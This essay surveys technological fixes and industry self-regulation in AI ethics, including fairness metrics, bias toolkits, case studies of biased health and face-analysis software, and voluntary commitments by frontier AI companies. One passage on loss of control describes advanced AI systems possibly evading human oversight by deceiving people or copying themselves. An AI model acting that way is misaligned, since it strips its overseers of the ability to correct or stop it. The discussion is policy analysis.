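# Technical Fixes and Industry Self-Regulation for AI Ethics: The Case, the Evidence and the Limits

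## What counts as a technical or voluntary fix for AI ethics

Technical and voluntary fixes for AI ethics are measures that require no new law and are meant to stop artificial intelligence from harming people. Some are software, such as a program that tests a hiring system for bias or a filter that blocks certain requests to a chatbot. Others are public promises that companies are not legally required to make or keep. Companies, universities, charities and governments have produced many of both since about 2016, and people disagree sharply about what they are good for, a disagreement that predates AI.

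### The technological fix and its critics

A technological fix is an attempt to solve a social problem with a device or program rather than by changing behaviour, institutions or law. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the term to 1965 and to Weinberg, a physicist who ran the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, asked how far engineers could get round social problems by turning them into technical ones. He argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in a way that harms others, and that the usual remedy is to persuade or force each of them to behave differently. He called this remedy "social engineering", by which he meant mostly law, along with moral teaching, schooling and organisation. It frustrated him because it is slow and often fails, while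 a technical device depends on decisions by far fewer people.

One of his examples is the intrauterine device, which requires a single decision, whereas a contraceptive pill works only if a woman remembers to take it every day. In another, the state could desalinate seawater instead of teaching Californians to waste less water. He also borrowed the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's idea that safer cars will cut road deaths sooner than a campaign for careful driving.

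In August 1965, police brutality set off six days of riots in Watts, a Black district of Los Angeles. According to a review of Johnston's book at Technology and Society, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science adviser that riots tend to happen in hot weather, and proposed air conditioners for people in the slums. In his 1966 article he listed the same idea among the "really fanciful" fixes. The usual worry about technological fixes is that they leave the cause of a problem in place, and air conditioners would not have changed the police.

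Weinberg partly shared this worry. He granted that fixes tend to be incomplete, can replace one social problem with another, and "will never replace social engineering". But he thought a fix could make a hopeless problem less hopeless and allow time for slower change.

Half a century later, the writer Evgeny Morozov criticized the thinking behind such fixes as "solutionism" in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, an interview with him from May of that year, Schüll quotes the book's definition of solutionism as recasting politics, public health, education and policing as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". Two of his complaints apply directly to AI. He told Schüll that lawyers and philosophers who want an "ethics of algorithms" ask how to build an ethical algorithm but not whether anyone should build it at all,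 for instance when its purpose is surveillance. He also objected to apps that regulate users where laws could have regulated industries. A calorie-counting app, for example, leaves the work to the eater and requires nothing of food companies.

Morozov accepted some devices. He kept his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timed lock so that he could write. When Schüll pressed him, he admitted that the safe was a private solution that did nothing about the companies that made constant connection normal.

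Weinberg and Morozov agree on more than their reputations suggest, since both held that a fix leaves the cause of a problem in place. But Weinberg expected societies to use the time a fix gives them to address the cause, while Morozov feared that the fix would replace the political argument and the cause would never be addressed. Much of the debate over AI ethics is about which of them is right. The same disagreement applies to companies' promises, which can either prepare the way for law or make it look unnecessary.

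### The harms at issue

The harms that these fixes address have little in common except that AI has a part in them.

Discrimination was the first problem to draw attention. Employers use software to rank job applicants, welfare agencies use it to decide whose claims to investigate, and police forces and courts use it to predict who will commit a crime. These systems learn from past records, and if the records reflect unequal treatment, the predictions can repeat it. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica claimed that a program used in US criminal courts was biased against Black defendants. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) counts the dispute over that program among the events that turned algorithmic fairness into a research field.

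False information became a concern in the same year, when invented stories spread on social media during the US presidential election. People wrote those stories, and ranking software helped spread them. AI systems can now generate both the text and the pictures, and chatbots also state falsehoods when nobody has asked them to.

Sexual deepfakes are realistic AI-made images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. Harm to children from chatbots covers sexual conversation with minors, encouragement of self-harm, and dependence on the program that displaces contact with other people.

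Unlike the others, the last harm on the list concerns what very capable systems might do in future. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Governments that met in Seoul in May 2024 recognised a version of this risk. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they noted that advanced systems might be able "to evade human oversight", whether by deceiving people or by copying and adapting themselves without help.

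These differences matter for the choice of remedy. Discrimination usually shows only as a pattern across thousands of decisions, so someone has to collect and compare the outcomes. A deepfake is a single act by a single user, and it harms the person depicted even if the system performs well on average. Loss of control has no long record of past cases to study, and a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge.

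### Three families of fix

**Automated checks before release.** An automated check is a program that tests an AI system or its data against a measurable standard. Suppose a bank has trained a model to approve or reject loan applications. Before the bank uses it, a developer runs the model on 2,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. It approves 600 of the men (60%) and 450 of the women (45%). The check reports the difference, 15 percentage points, or the ratio, 0.75, and raises a warning if the figure falls outside a limit the developer has set. The difference and the ratio are both fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare how a system treats different groups of people. Other metrics compare errors, such as how often the model rejects applicants in each group who would have repaid.

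Developers usually take such checks from a toolkit, a package of software, checklists or forms meant to help them find and fix ethical problems. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presented IBM's free package, which offered more than 71 metrics for measuring bias and nine methods for reducing it. These methods let a developer alter the data before the model learns from it, alter the learning itself, or adjust the model's predictions afterwards. Adjusting predictions is the easiest to add to an existing system because the model doesn't have to be retrained. Microsoft's Fairlearn is a similar package. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), it concentrates on two sorts of harm to groups: unfair allocation, as when a system withholds loans or jobs, and poor quality of service, as when a product works worse for some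 people than for others.

**Guardrails in running products.** A guardrail is a measure inside a running AI product that blocks, refuses, labels or limits harmful use or output. For example, if someone uploads a picture of a classmate to a photo-editing app and asks it to remove the clothes, a separate program can detect the request and refuse it before it reaches the image generator. Other guardrails inspect the finished output, restrict a feature to adults, or label AI-made pictures.

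A check assesses a whole system, usually once per version, while a guardrail must screen each use within a moment, including when users are trying to get past it. A guardrail can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, and tightening it to prevent the first error tends to cause more of the second.

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make or keep. For example, a company might promise to mark AI-made pictures so that viewers can recognise them. In **self-regulation**, companies go further and write, apply and enforce a whole set of rules for themselves, individually or as an industry. The companies that build the most capable models have a special form of self-regulation called a **safety framework**, a document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

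The families overlap in practice. The promise to mark pictures is a commitment, but the mark is a guardrail, and a company that promises to test its models will probably use automated checks. The same software can also be either a voluntary fix or a legal requirement. If a legislature orders every employer to run a bias test, the test may be the same program that some employers ran by choice last year, but now an official can ask for the result and punish any employer that doesn't have one.

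### From principles to commitments

Green writes that after the scandals of 2016 and the next few years, many people in technology companies and universities concluded that engineers had paid too little attention to ethics. The natural first response was to write down ethical principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines for AI and found that 88% of them came out after 2016. Private companies wrote 19, government agencies wrote 18, and the rest came from universities, professional societies, charities and international bodies. Google, Microsoft and IBM published principles in this period, and several companies added ethics teams or advisory boards.

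The documents named similar principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. But Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers differed over what the principles meant, whom they bound and how to carry them out. On transparency, for instance, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

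A principle such as "AI systems should treat all people fairly", which Microsoft adopted, gives a programmer no specific task. Toolkits were meant to fill this gap. In 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360, and the Institute for the Future and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, released the Ethical OS Toolkit. The latter uses prompts and checklists to help developers think about how their product might affect people, and contains no bias-testing software. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) listed 57 candidate toolkits found in mid-2021 and described toolkits as the dominant form of help for people who work on AI ethics.

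After chatbots that could write about almost anything reached a mass public in late 2022, attention moved to the handful of firms that built the models behind them. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the promises that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the US government on 21 July 2023. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect the files that make up a trained model from theft, to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, to develop ways of marking AI-made content, such as watermarks, and to publish what their systems can and cannot do. The administration described the promises as one step and said it was also preparing an executive order and would seek legislation.

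At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which the UK and South Korea hosted, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they promised to publish safety frameworks. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Most recently, six US companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

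None of these stages replaced the one before. Companies still publish principles, and developers still download toolkits.

### Five positions and five questions

There are five main positions on these fixes. Supporters of software tools hold that developers can find and reduce many harms once they measure them. Supporters of self-governance hold that the industry can write and apply workable rules for itself. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), for example, welcomes the September 2026 accord as in many ways a positive step. A third group holds that ethics is not a property of software. The London think tank Chatham House argues that ethical AI may therefore require uncomfortable reform of the organisations and societies that use it. A fourth group objects that voluntary ethics keeps binding law away, and some of its members accuse companies of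 ethics washing, which means talking about ethics to deflect criticism or regulation without changing their conduct. A fifth group takes a position between self-governance and full state control. It would let an industry write or apply its own rules, provided that outside auditors examine the companies and a public authority can inspect and punish them.

Values divide these camps, but so do beliefs about matters of fact, and five questions carry most of the weight:

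1. Can a program measure fairness or harm well enough for anyone to rely on the result?
2. Do ethics tools and codes change what developers build?
3. Do guardrails prevent harm in the products that people use?
4. Do companies keep their voluntary commitments when keeping them is costly?
5. Do legal duties change what companies do more than promises?

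## The case for checking and correcting AI with software tools

Supporters of software tools begin by comparing biased programs with biased people. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, drew on two of his own studies, one of biased people and one of a biased algorithm. For the first, published in 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, giving a random half of them distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names drew 50% more calls for interview. The study took months of collecting advertisements, faxing résumés and checking voicemail for replies. It showed that employers discriminated on average but not which firms did, and the economists had no reliable way to change a hiring manager's mind.

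The other study, from 2019, was about a program that hospitals use to pick patients for extra care. The researchers could test what the program would do with a patient, repeat the test hundreds of thousands of times, and compare the results for Black and white patients. They then built a prototype that corrected the bias. Mullainathan wrote that software can be updated, while the "wetware" in human brains has so far proved much less pliable.

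Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and a colleague turned this comparison into a legal argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). A manager accused of discrimination may lie about why one applicant seemed better than another, or may not know. Kleinberg and his colleagues concede that nobody can tell from a program's code alone what it will do, but an investigator can run the program, change one fact about an applicant, and run it again.

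An investigator can also examine how people built the program. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people usually call by one name, "algorithm". The "trainer" takes past records and a goal, such as finding salespeople who will bring in the most revenue, and produces the "screener", which scores each new applicant. People choose the records, the goal and the facts that the screener may use. If women score lower than men, the investigator can test each of these choices, and may also find that the gap comes from outside the decision, for instance from worse schools.

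A program may need data on race to be fair. Suppose teachers write weaker letters of recommendation for Black students than for equally good white students. Only a program with data on race can detect that Black students later do better at college than their letters predict, and adjust for it. Yet discrimination law often tries to prevent decision-makers from considering race at all.

The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth make a similar case from the designer's side in their 2019 book *The Ethical Algorithm*. They want people to define values such as fairness and privacy precisely enough for a designer to build them into a program. They expect trade-offs. A designer can calculate how much accuracy a program loses as it is made fairer and plot this as a curve, but people still have to choose a point on it.

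These arguments do not support leaving the matter to developers. Mullainathan argued that algorithms could reduce discrimination given "proper regulation", which he thought the United States lacked. He wanted companies to store the data behind their algorithms, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues warned that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They defend the possibility of testing and repair, which depends on someone having access to the program and its data.

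Investigators can now measure some human bias from records too, which narrows the contrast between people and software a little, although a manager is still harder to correct than a program. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method for finding "unjustified" disparities in both kinds of decision, such as hiring that favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended them.

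### How fairness metrics work

Before a program can test for unfairness, someone has to define it as a quantity. Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, reviewed 45 software-engineering papers and found that all defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results. Nineteen also treated it as a formal property of the system, which engineers could state mathematically and verify.

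Suppose a welfare agency uses a program to flag people for fraud investigation, and wants to know how it treats two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people have committed fraud. The program flags 500 people and is right about 400 of them. In group B, 200 people have committed fraud, and the program flags 200 and is right about 160. Suppose also that the agency eventually learns the truth about everyone. (In practice it would usually learn the truth only about people it investigated.) Each person then falls into one of four categories, where "positive" means that the program flagged the person:

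| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): fraud, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| False positives (FP): no fraud, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False negatives (FN): fraud, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives (TN): no fraud, not flagged | 400 | 760 |

The base rate, the share of people who really committed fraud, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The common fairness metrics all come from the four counts:

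| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Formula | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% | No |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: share of real cases flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | True positive rate, and also false positive rate: share of honest people flagged | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 100/500 = 20% | 80% and 40/800 = 5% | No |
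| Predictive parity | Share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | Yes |

The agency can truthfully say that flags are equally reliable in both groups, since 80% are correct in each, and that the program catches the same share of fraud in both. But honest members of group A can truthfully complain that they are four times as likely to be investigated as honest members of group B. Overall accuracy does not settle this dispute. The program classifies 80% of group A and 92% of group B correctly, and the difference arises mostly because group B contains more honest people who are correctly left alone.

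The name of a metric can also be misleading. Equal opportunity is usually meant to protect people's access to something good. In a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus give the example of a lender, which satisfies the metric by approving the same share of creditworthy people in each group. In a fraud program, the good outcome is being left alone. If the developer codes that outcome as the positive one, equal opportunity compares the shares of honest people whom the program leaves alone. Those shares are 80% in group A (400 of 500) and 95% in group B (760 of 800), so the program now fails the test it has just passed.

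Some users of these metrics allow some difference between groups. Kusner and Loftus describe the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the acceptance rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most accepted group. The fraud program leaves alone 50% of group A and 80% of group B. If being left alone counts as acceptance, the ratio is 0.625 and the program fails the rule.

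Supporters do not treat disagreements between fairness measures as a defect of measurement, because mathematicians have proved that some are unavoidable when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. A human investigator who flagged the same people would face the same conflicts, but no one would notice them. Kleinberg and colleagues see it as a benefit that an algorithm forces an institution to state which trade-off it accepts.

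### How developers correct a model

A developer who finds a gap can intervene before, during or after training. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) gives an example of each.

Disparate impact removal is applied to the data before training. The developer adjusts a feature such as income until its distribution is similar across groups, such as men and women, but keeps the order within each group, so the highest-earning woman still has the highest income among women. A model trained on the adjusted data cannot use income as easily to tell men from women.

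Training normally adjusts a model's settings to minimize errors. A method called Prejudice Remover adds a penalty that grows as the predictions depend more on a protected attribute such as race or sex. The developer decides how much weight to give the penalty relative to accuracy.

Reject option classification is applied after training. Among people whose scores lie close to the cut-off, where the model is least certain, it gives members of the disadvantaged group the favourable result. The fraud agency could do something similar by setting separate cut-offs for each group, and the software would apply whichever ones it chose. Suppose the agency can carry out 700 investigations and wants demographic parity, which means 350 flags in each group. Group B contains only 200 real cases, so at least 150 of its 350 flags would fall on honest people, and the agency would miss at least 150 real cases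 in group A. If the agency instead raised the cut-off for group A until the false positive rates matched, it would spare honest people but probably miss more fraud.

According to *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 44.8% of the GitHub projects it examined applied a correction during training and 37.9% applied one before it. Developers then generally recalculated the metrics to see whether the correction had worked.

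Toolkits package this routine. With AI Fairness 360, the developer loads the data, specifies the protected attribute, the privileged group and the favourable outcome, and chooses a metric. The software computes the gap, applies the correction the developer selects, and computes the gap again. Mim describes other tools that only measure bias, and some, such as Deon, that produce an ethics checklist for a project. Of the 62 fairness projects Mim found on GitHub, 20 were still actively maintained.

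In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested Microsoft's Fairlearn in detail on records from COMPAS, the US court program that ProPublica had accused of bias in 2016. They first measured how much of the disparity came from the data and how much from training. On a ratio where 1 means equal treatment of Black and other defendants, the data scored 0.48 and a simple model trained on them scored 0.38, so training had made the disparity worse. They then used Fairlearn to generate a range of models, from the most accurate to one that gave Black and other defendants low-risk ratings at nearly equal rates. The last model's accuracy was lower by 30.93% for Black defendants and by 4.51% for everyone else.

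Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute that fairness reduces accuracy as much as it appears to. The records show who was arrested again, and if police arrest Black people more readily, a model can score well by reproducing that pattern. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be no real loss. It is hard to say how much because, as they note, reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. Their evidence undermines the usual estimate of the loss but doesn't provide a better one.

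Two kinds of document accompany the software: datasheets for datasets and model cards. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, modeled on the sheets that describe the properties of electronic components. Whoever releases a dataset answers standard questions about why and how they collected it, whom it covers, and which uses they advise against. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, do the same for a trained model. A card lists the model's intended uses and gives error rates separately for different groups, so readers can see whether a model that is accurate on average does badly for one of them. A hospital or court can consult these documents before buying a system, although the documents don't correct the problems they reveal.

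### A health-care program that predicted the wrong thing

Mullainathan's hospital study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019), is a good test of this case because the researchers had unusual access. They examined a commercial program that scores patients so that hospitals can offer the neediest ones extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such programs to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the program's inputs, scores and goal, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

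The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. Among patients at that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The program did not use race as an input. The disparity arose because the program predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several likely reasons, including poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

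The program predicted costs with almost no bias between Black and white patients. In the middle of the score range, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A developer who compared predicted with actual costs for each group, as many fairness tests do, would have found little wrong. The researchers found the bias because they compared the scores with how ill the patients were, which the program had never been trained to predict.

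They then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted total cost.

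Obermeyer and colleagues also report that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. It measures the size of the disparity, and no retrained model came near it.

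The study also found that the doctors who were supposed to correct the program removed very little of its bias. They received information about every patient above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, 18.3% would have been Black. A model that selected the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

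The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million of its own insured patients. Comparing patients with the same scores, the company found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This test used stored records, and when the article appeared, the two sides still only planned to put the improvement into a later version of the product. That December, Mullainathan wrote that the researchers had also offered health systems free help in building an unbiased version and that many had accepted.

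The repair used none of the special correction methods. Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise that they changed only the training target. This supports the claim that people can find and fix a program's bias, but it is weaker evidence for toolkits, because the developer could not have learned from any package that cost was a poor substitute for illness.

### Face analysis after public exposure

The other well-known success began with an audit called Gender Shades. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female. The usual test sets consisted largely of lighter-skinned men, so they assembled pictures of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. That December they sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++, and in February 2018 they published them,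 naming the companies.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the others in just over six months. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank at every company:

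| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |

No group lost accuracy as a result, and overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points. When a program does badly on a group because its developers neglected that group, correcting the neglect can help that group without hurting another. This differs from the fraud example, where any change in the flags moves a burden from some people to others.

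Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misjudged 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misjudged 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. The contrast with the companies named in the first audit suggests that publicity pushed those companies to act, but doesn't prove it, since nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have improved too.

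There are other reasons for caution. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the repeat audit found 16.97%. The rates differ because IBM counted only guesses its program made with at least 99% confidence. Success at guessing sex also does not carry over to recognising individuals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

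The companies fixed the fault under outside pressure, after independent researchers had measured it and told the public. They could have run the same test before they sold their products.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Both successes predate chatbots and concern programs that return a score or a label. Recent work applies the same approach to AI that writes programs. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) tested code that language models had written to make decisions about people. The code initially scored 0.78 for sex on the study's measure of bias. Giving the models a few examples lowered the score to 0.41, having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.05, and combining the two by showing them worked examples of the reasoning lowered it to zero. Only restricting which personal attributes the code could use did not correct the bias evenly.

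In another experiment, *Fairness Invariants* (2026), researchers derived rules describing the kinds of case in which a program discriminates, meaning that a person's result depends on a protected attribute. When a new case fits a rule, the system withholds its decision and passes the case to a human reviewer. The remaining discriminatory cases fell to zero in four of six tests and from 2,250 to 2 in another, and the programs performed about as well as before. The rules also flagged a few harmless cases.

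These are large effects, but they come from laboratory tests, and other experiments have been less encouraging. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compared eight correction methods on 44 prediction tasks from social, financial and medical settings, and found that improving results for one group often made them worse for another. A method can narrow a gap by making the better-off group's results worse, which looks like progress if only the gap is measured.

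*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that tests whether each decision would have been different for a person of another sex or race. The researchers tried it on Adult, a standard set of US census records. When they corrected every decision the tool flagged, the ratio between the sexes' rates of favourable results rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the 0.80 that the 80% rule requires. The remaining gap came from facts that look like merit, such as education and hours worked, which differ between men and women in the records. The researchers therefore recommend using the tool to find suspect decisions and leaving the correction to human reviewers, who would need to do better than the doctors in the hospital study.

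## The case for letting the AI industry govern itself

A program that tests for bias helps only if someone decides to run it and act on the result. Supporters of self-governance would leave those decisions to the companies that build AI. The Trump administration has made this its policy for the most capable systems, usually called frontier models, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, largely approves. Gary Marchant and other scholars of "soft law" defend a more modest version. Soft law consists of codes, standards and promises that set expectations for conduct but that no authority directly enforces. These scholars mostly see it as a stopgap until legislators act, or as a supplement to the laws they pass.

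It is less clear whether company leaders favour self-regulation. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but differed over Washington's role. All three companies later signed the voluntary September 2026 accord, but because their leaders had already proposed regulation, the signatures are poor evidence that they think promises are enough.

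### Who knows the systems best

The people who train a frontier model know more about it than anyone outside the company. President Trump made this argument on the day of the accord, telling reporters that the models are "very complex" and that it is very hard for somebody to come in and examine them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Some of Trump's opponents share the premise. In *Companies Can’t Afford to Wait for Congress to Get it Right*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Mbamalu and John (2026) also argue that technology executives are best placed to foresee what their products will do to people, while lawmakers concentrate on harm that has already happened. They want companies to act now because Congress is slow, but they don't suggest that Congress should stay away.

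The argument that AI companies should govern themselves because they know their systems best assumes that a company will look for the harm it causes and act on what it finds. In the hospital case, the manufacturer had the data to discover that its program underrated Black patients' needs, but outside researchers found the fault. According to Duball's account of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models, and nobody heeded them. Months later, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was hacked, and OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack.

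The administration has also acted as if outsiders can learn something useful from examining a model. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), an executive order lets companies give national security agencies early access to the systems that are best at hacking. The agencies cannot block a launch, but if they can usefully examine a model when a company volunteers it, the model's complexity does not explain why they could not have a legal right to examine it.

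Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, accepts that government alone lacks the "agility and expertise" to govern AI, but rejects leaving the task to companies. Sharma blames engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Sharma proposes making AI engineering a profession like medicine, in which engineers would need a licence, write their own technical and ethical standards, and discipline one another. This is a form of self-regulation, but it would take power away from companies, and only a law could make the licence compulsory.

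### Speed and revision

Scholars of soft law call the gap between technology and legislation the "pacing problem". A legislature may need years to pass a statute, while AI companies release new models every few months. In December 2024, for example, a House task force published principles and ideas for AI legislation. Less than two years later, at the time of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made them "obsolete", according to Duball.

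A law passed too early can also lock in a bad practice. If Congress had required every employer in 2018 to run a particular bias test, employers might still be running it, even if researchers had since found flaws in it. A company or standards body can try a rule for six months and then rewrite it.

This is a strong argument against writing technical details into statutes, but a weaker one against statutes in general. A legislature can impose a broad duty, such as testing for severe dangers and publishing the results, and let an agency set and update the method. Johnson also blamed "elusive" consensus, a political obstacle that would remain even if the technology stopped changing. Easy revision also has a drawback, because a company can weaken its rules as quickly as it can improve them, and companies have done both.

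### Borders and small firms

Laws mostly stop at national borders, while a company can apply one set of rules wherever it sells its product. One international attempt at voluntary rules is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts ten companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral, along with six countries, including Canada and Bahrain. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits to risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Voluntary rules can apply across borders, but companies can decline to join, and if the rules are expensive to follow, those that decline gain an advantage over those that joined.

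Cato objects to regulation partly because of the number of regulators. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) discusses a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell and warns that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Londono argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it were "unifying" and "preemptive", meaning that it would override state laws. This argument supports having one law instead of fifty, but someone who accepts it could still want that law to be strict.

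Opponents of early regulation often add that it shuts out small firms. Reading the rules and documenting compliance costs a company of ten people almost as much as a company of ten thousand, and the larger company can spread the expense over far more sales. But legislators can exempt firms below a certain size, and voluntary rules can burden small firms too. The September accord calls for an internal checking team, an outside auditor and independent directors. If customers and insurers come to expect these from every company, start-ups will have to pay for arrangements that six very large companies agreed among themselves.

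### Cooperation between rivals

A company that delays a release to make a model safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this pressure could lead to a race to the bottom on safety, and that companies could reduce the danger by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources. But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead worries that fear of an investigation will deter cooperation even when the public would benefit.

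The International Center for Law & Economics raised the same problem in 2026, telling regulators that the damage is hard to see because it consists of joint projects that firms narrow, delay or abandon while they are unsure what is legal. The two federal antitrust agencies had already given firms this kind of reassurance in 2014, when they published non-binding guidance that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking the law. An industry that wants to govern itself may therefore need the government's help to start.

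Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more optimistic after the accord. Duball quotes him saying that the developers are "moving together as one" and that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, there is no race for a voluntary accord to restrain. On Felstead's account, though, each signatory has a reason to break its word when a rival pulls ahead, and the others will want a way to detect this.

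### From principles to promises

Company principles are the oldest voluntary measure, and some companies have set up boards to apply them. At Microsoft and IBM, staff refer sensitive projects, such as face recognition for the police, to a central office or committee, which can impose conditions on a project or reject it. The reviewers are mostly employees, and the company decides how much of their reasoning to publish.

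The White House commitments of July 2023 were more specific. The seven companies made eight promises about future models more powerful than any then on the market:

1. to have people inside and outside the company attack the models in search of dangers, a practice known as red-teaming
2. to share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments
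3. to protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from thieves and disloyal staff
4. to reward or encourage outsiders who report flaws
5. to develop ways for users to tell whether sound or pictures are AI-made
6. to publish each model's abilities, limits and suitable uses
7. to give priority to research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

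The companies said they meant to keep these promises until regulation covering much the same ground took effect.

Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* found several gaps in the commitments. The promise to mark AI-made content did not appear to cover text. The companies did not explain how they would decide whether to let the public download a model. They also promised red-teaming without saying how the results would affect release decisions, so a company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

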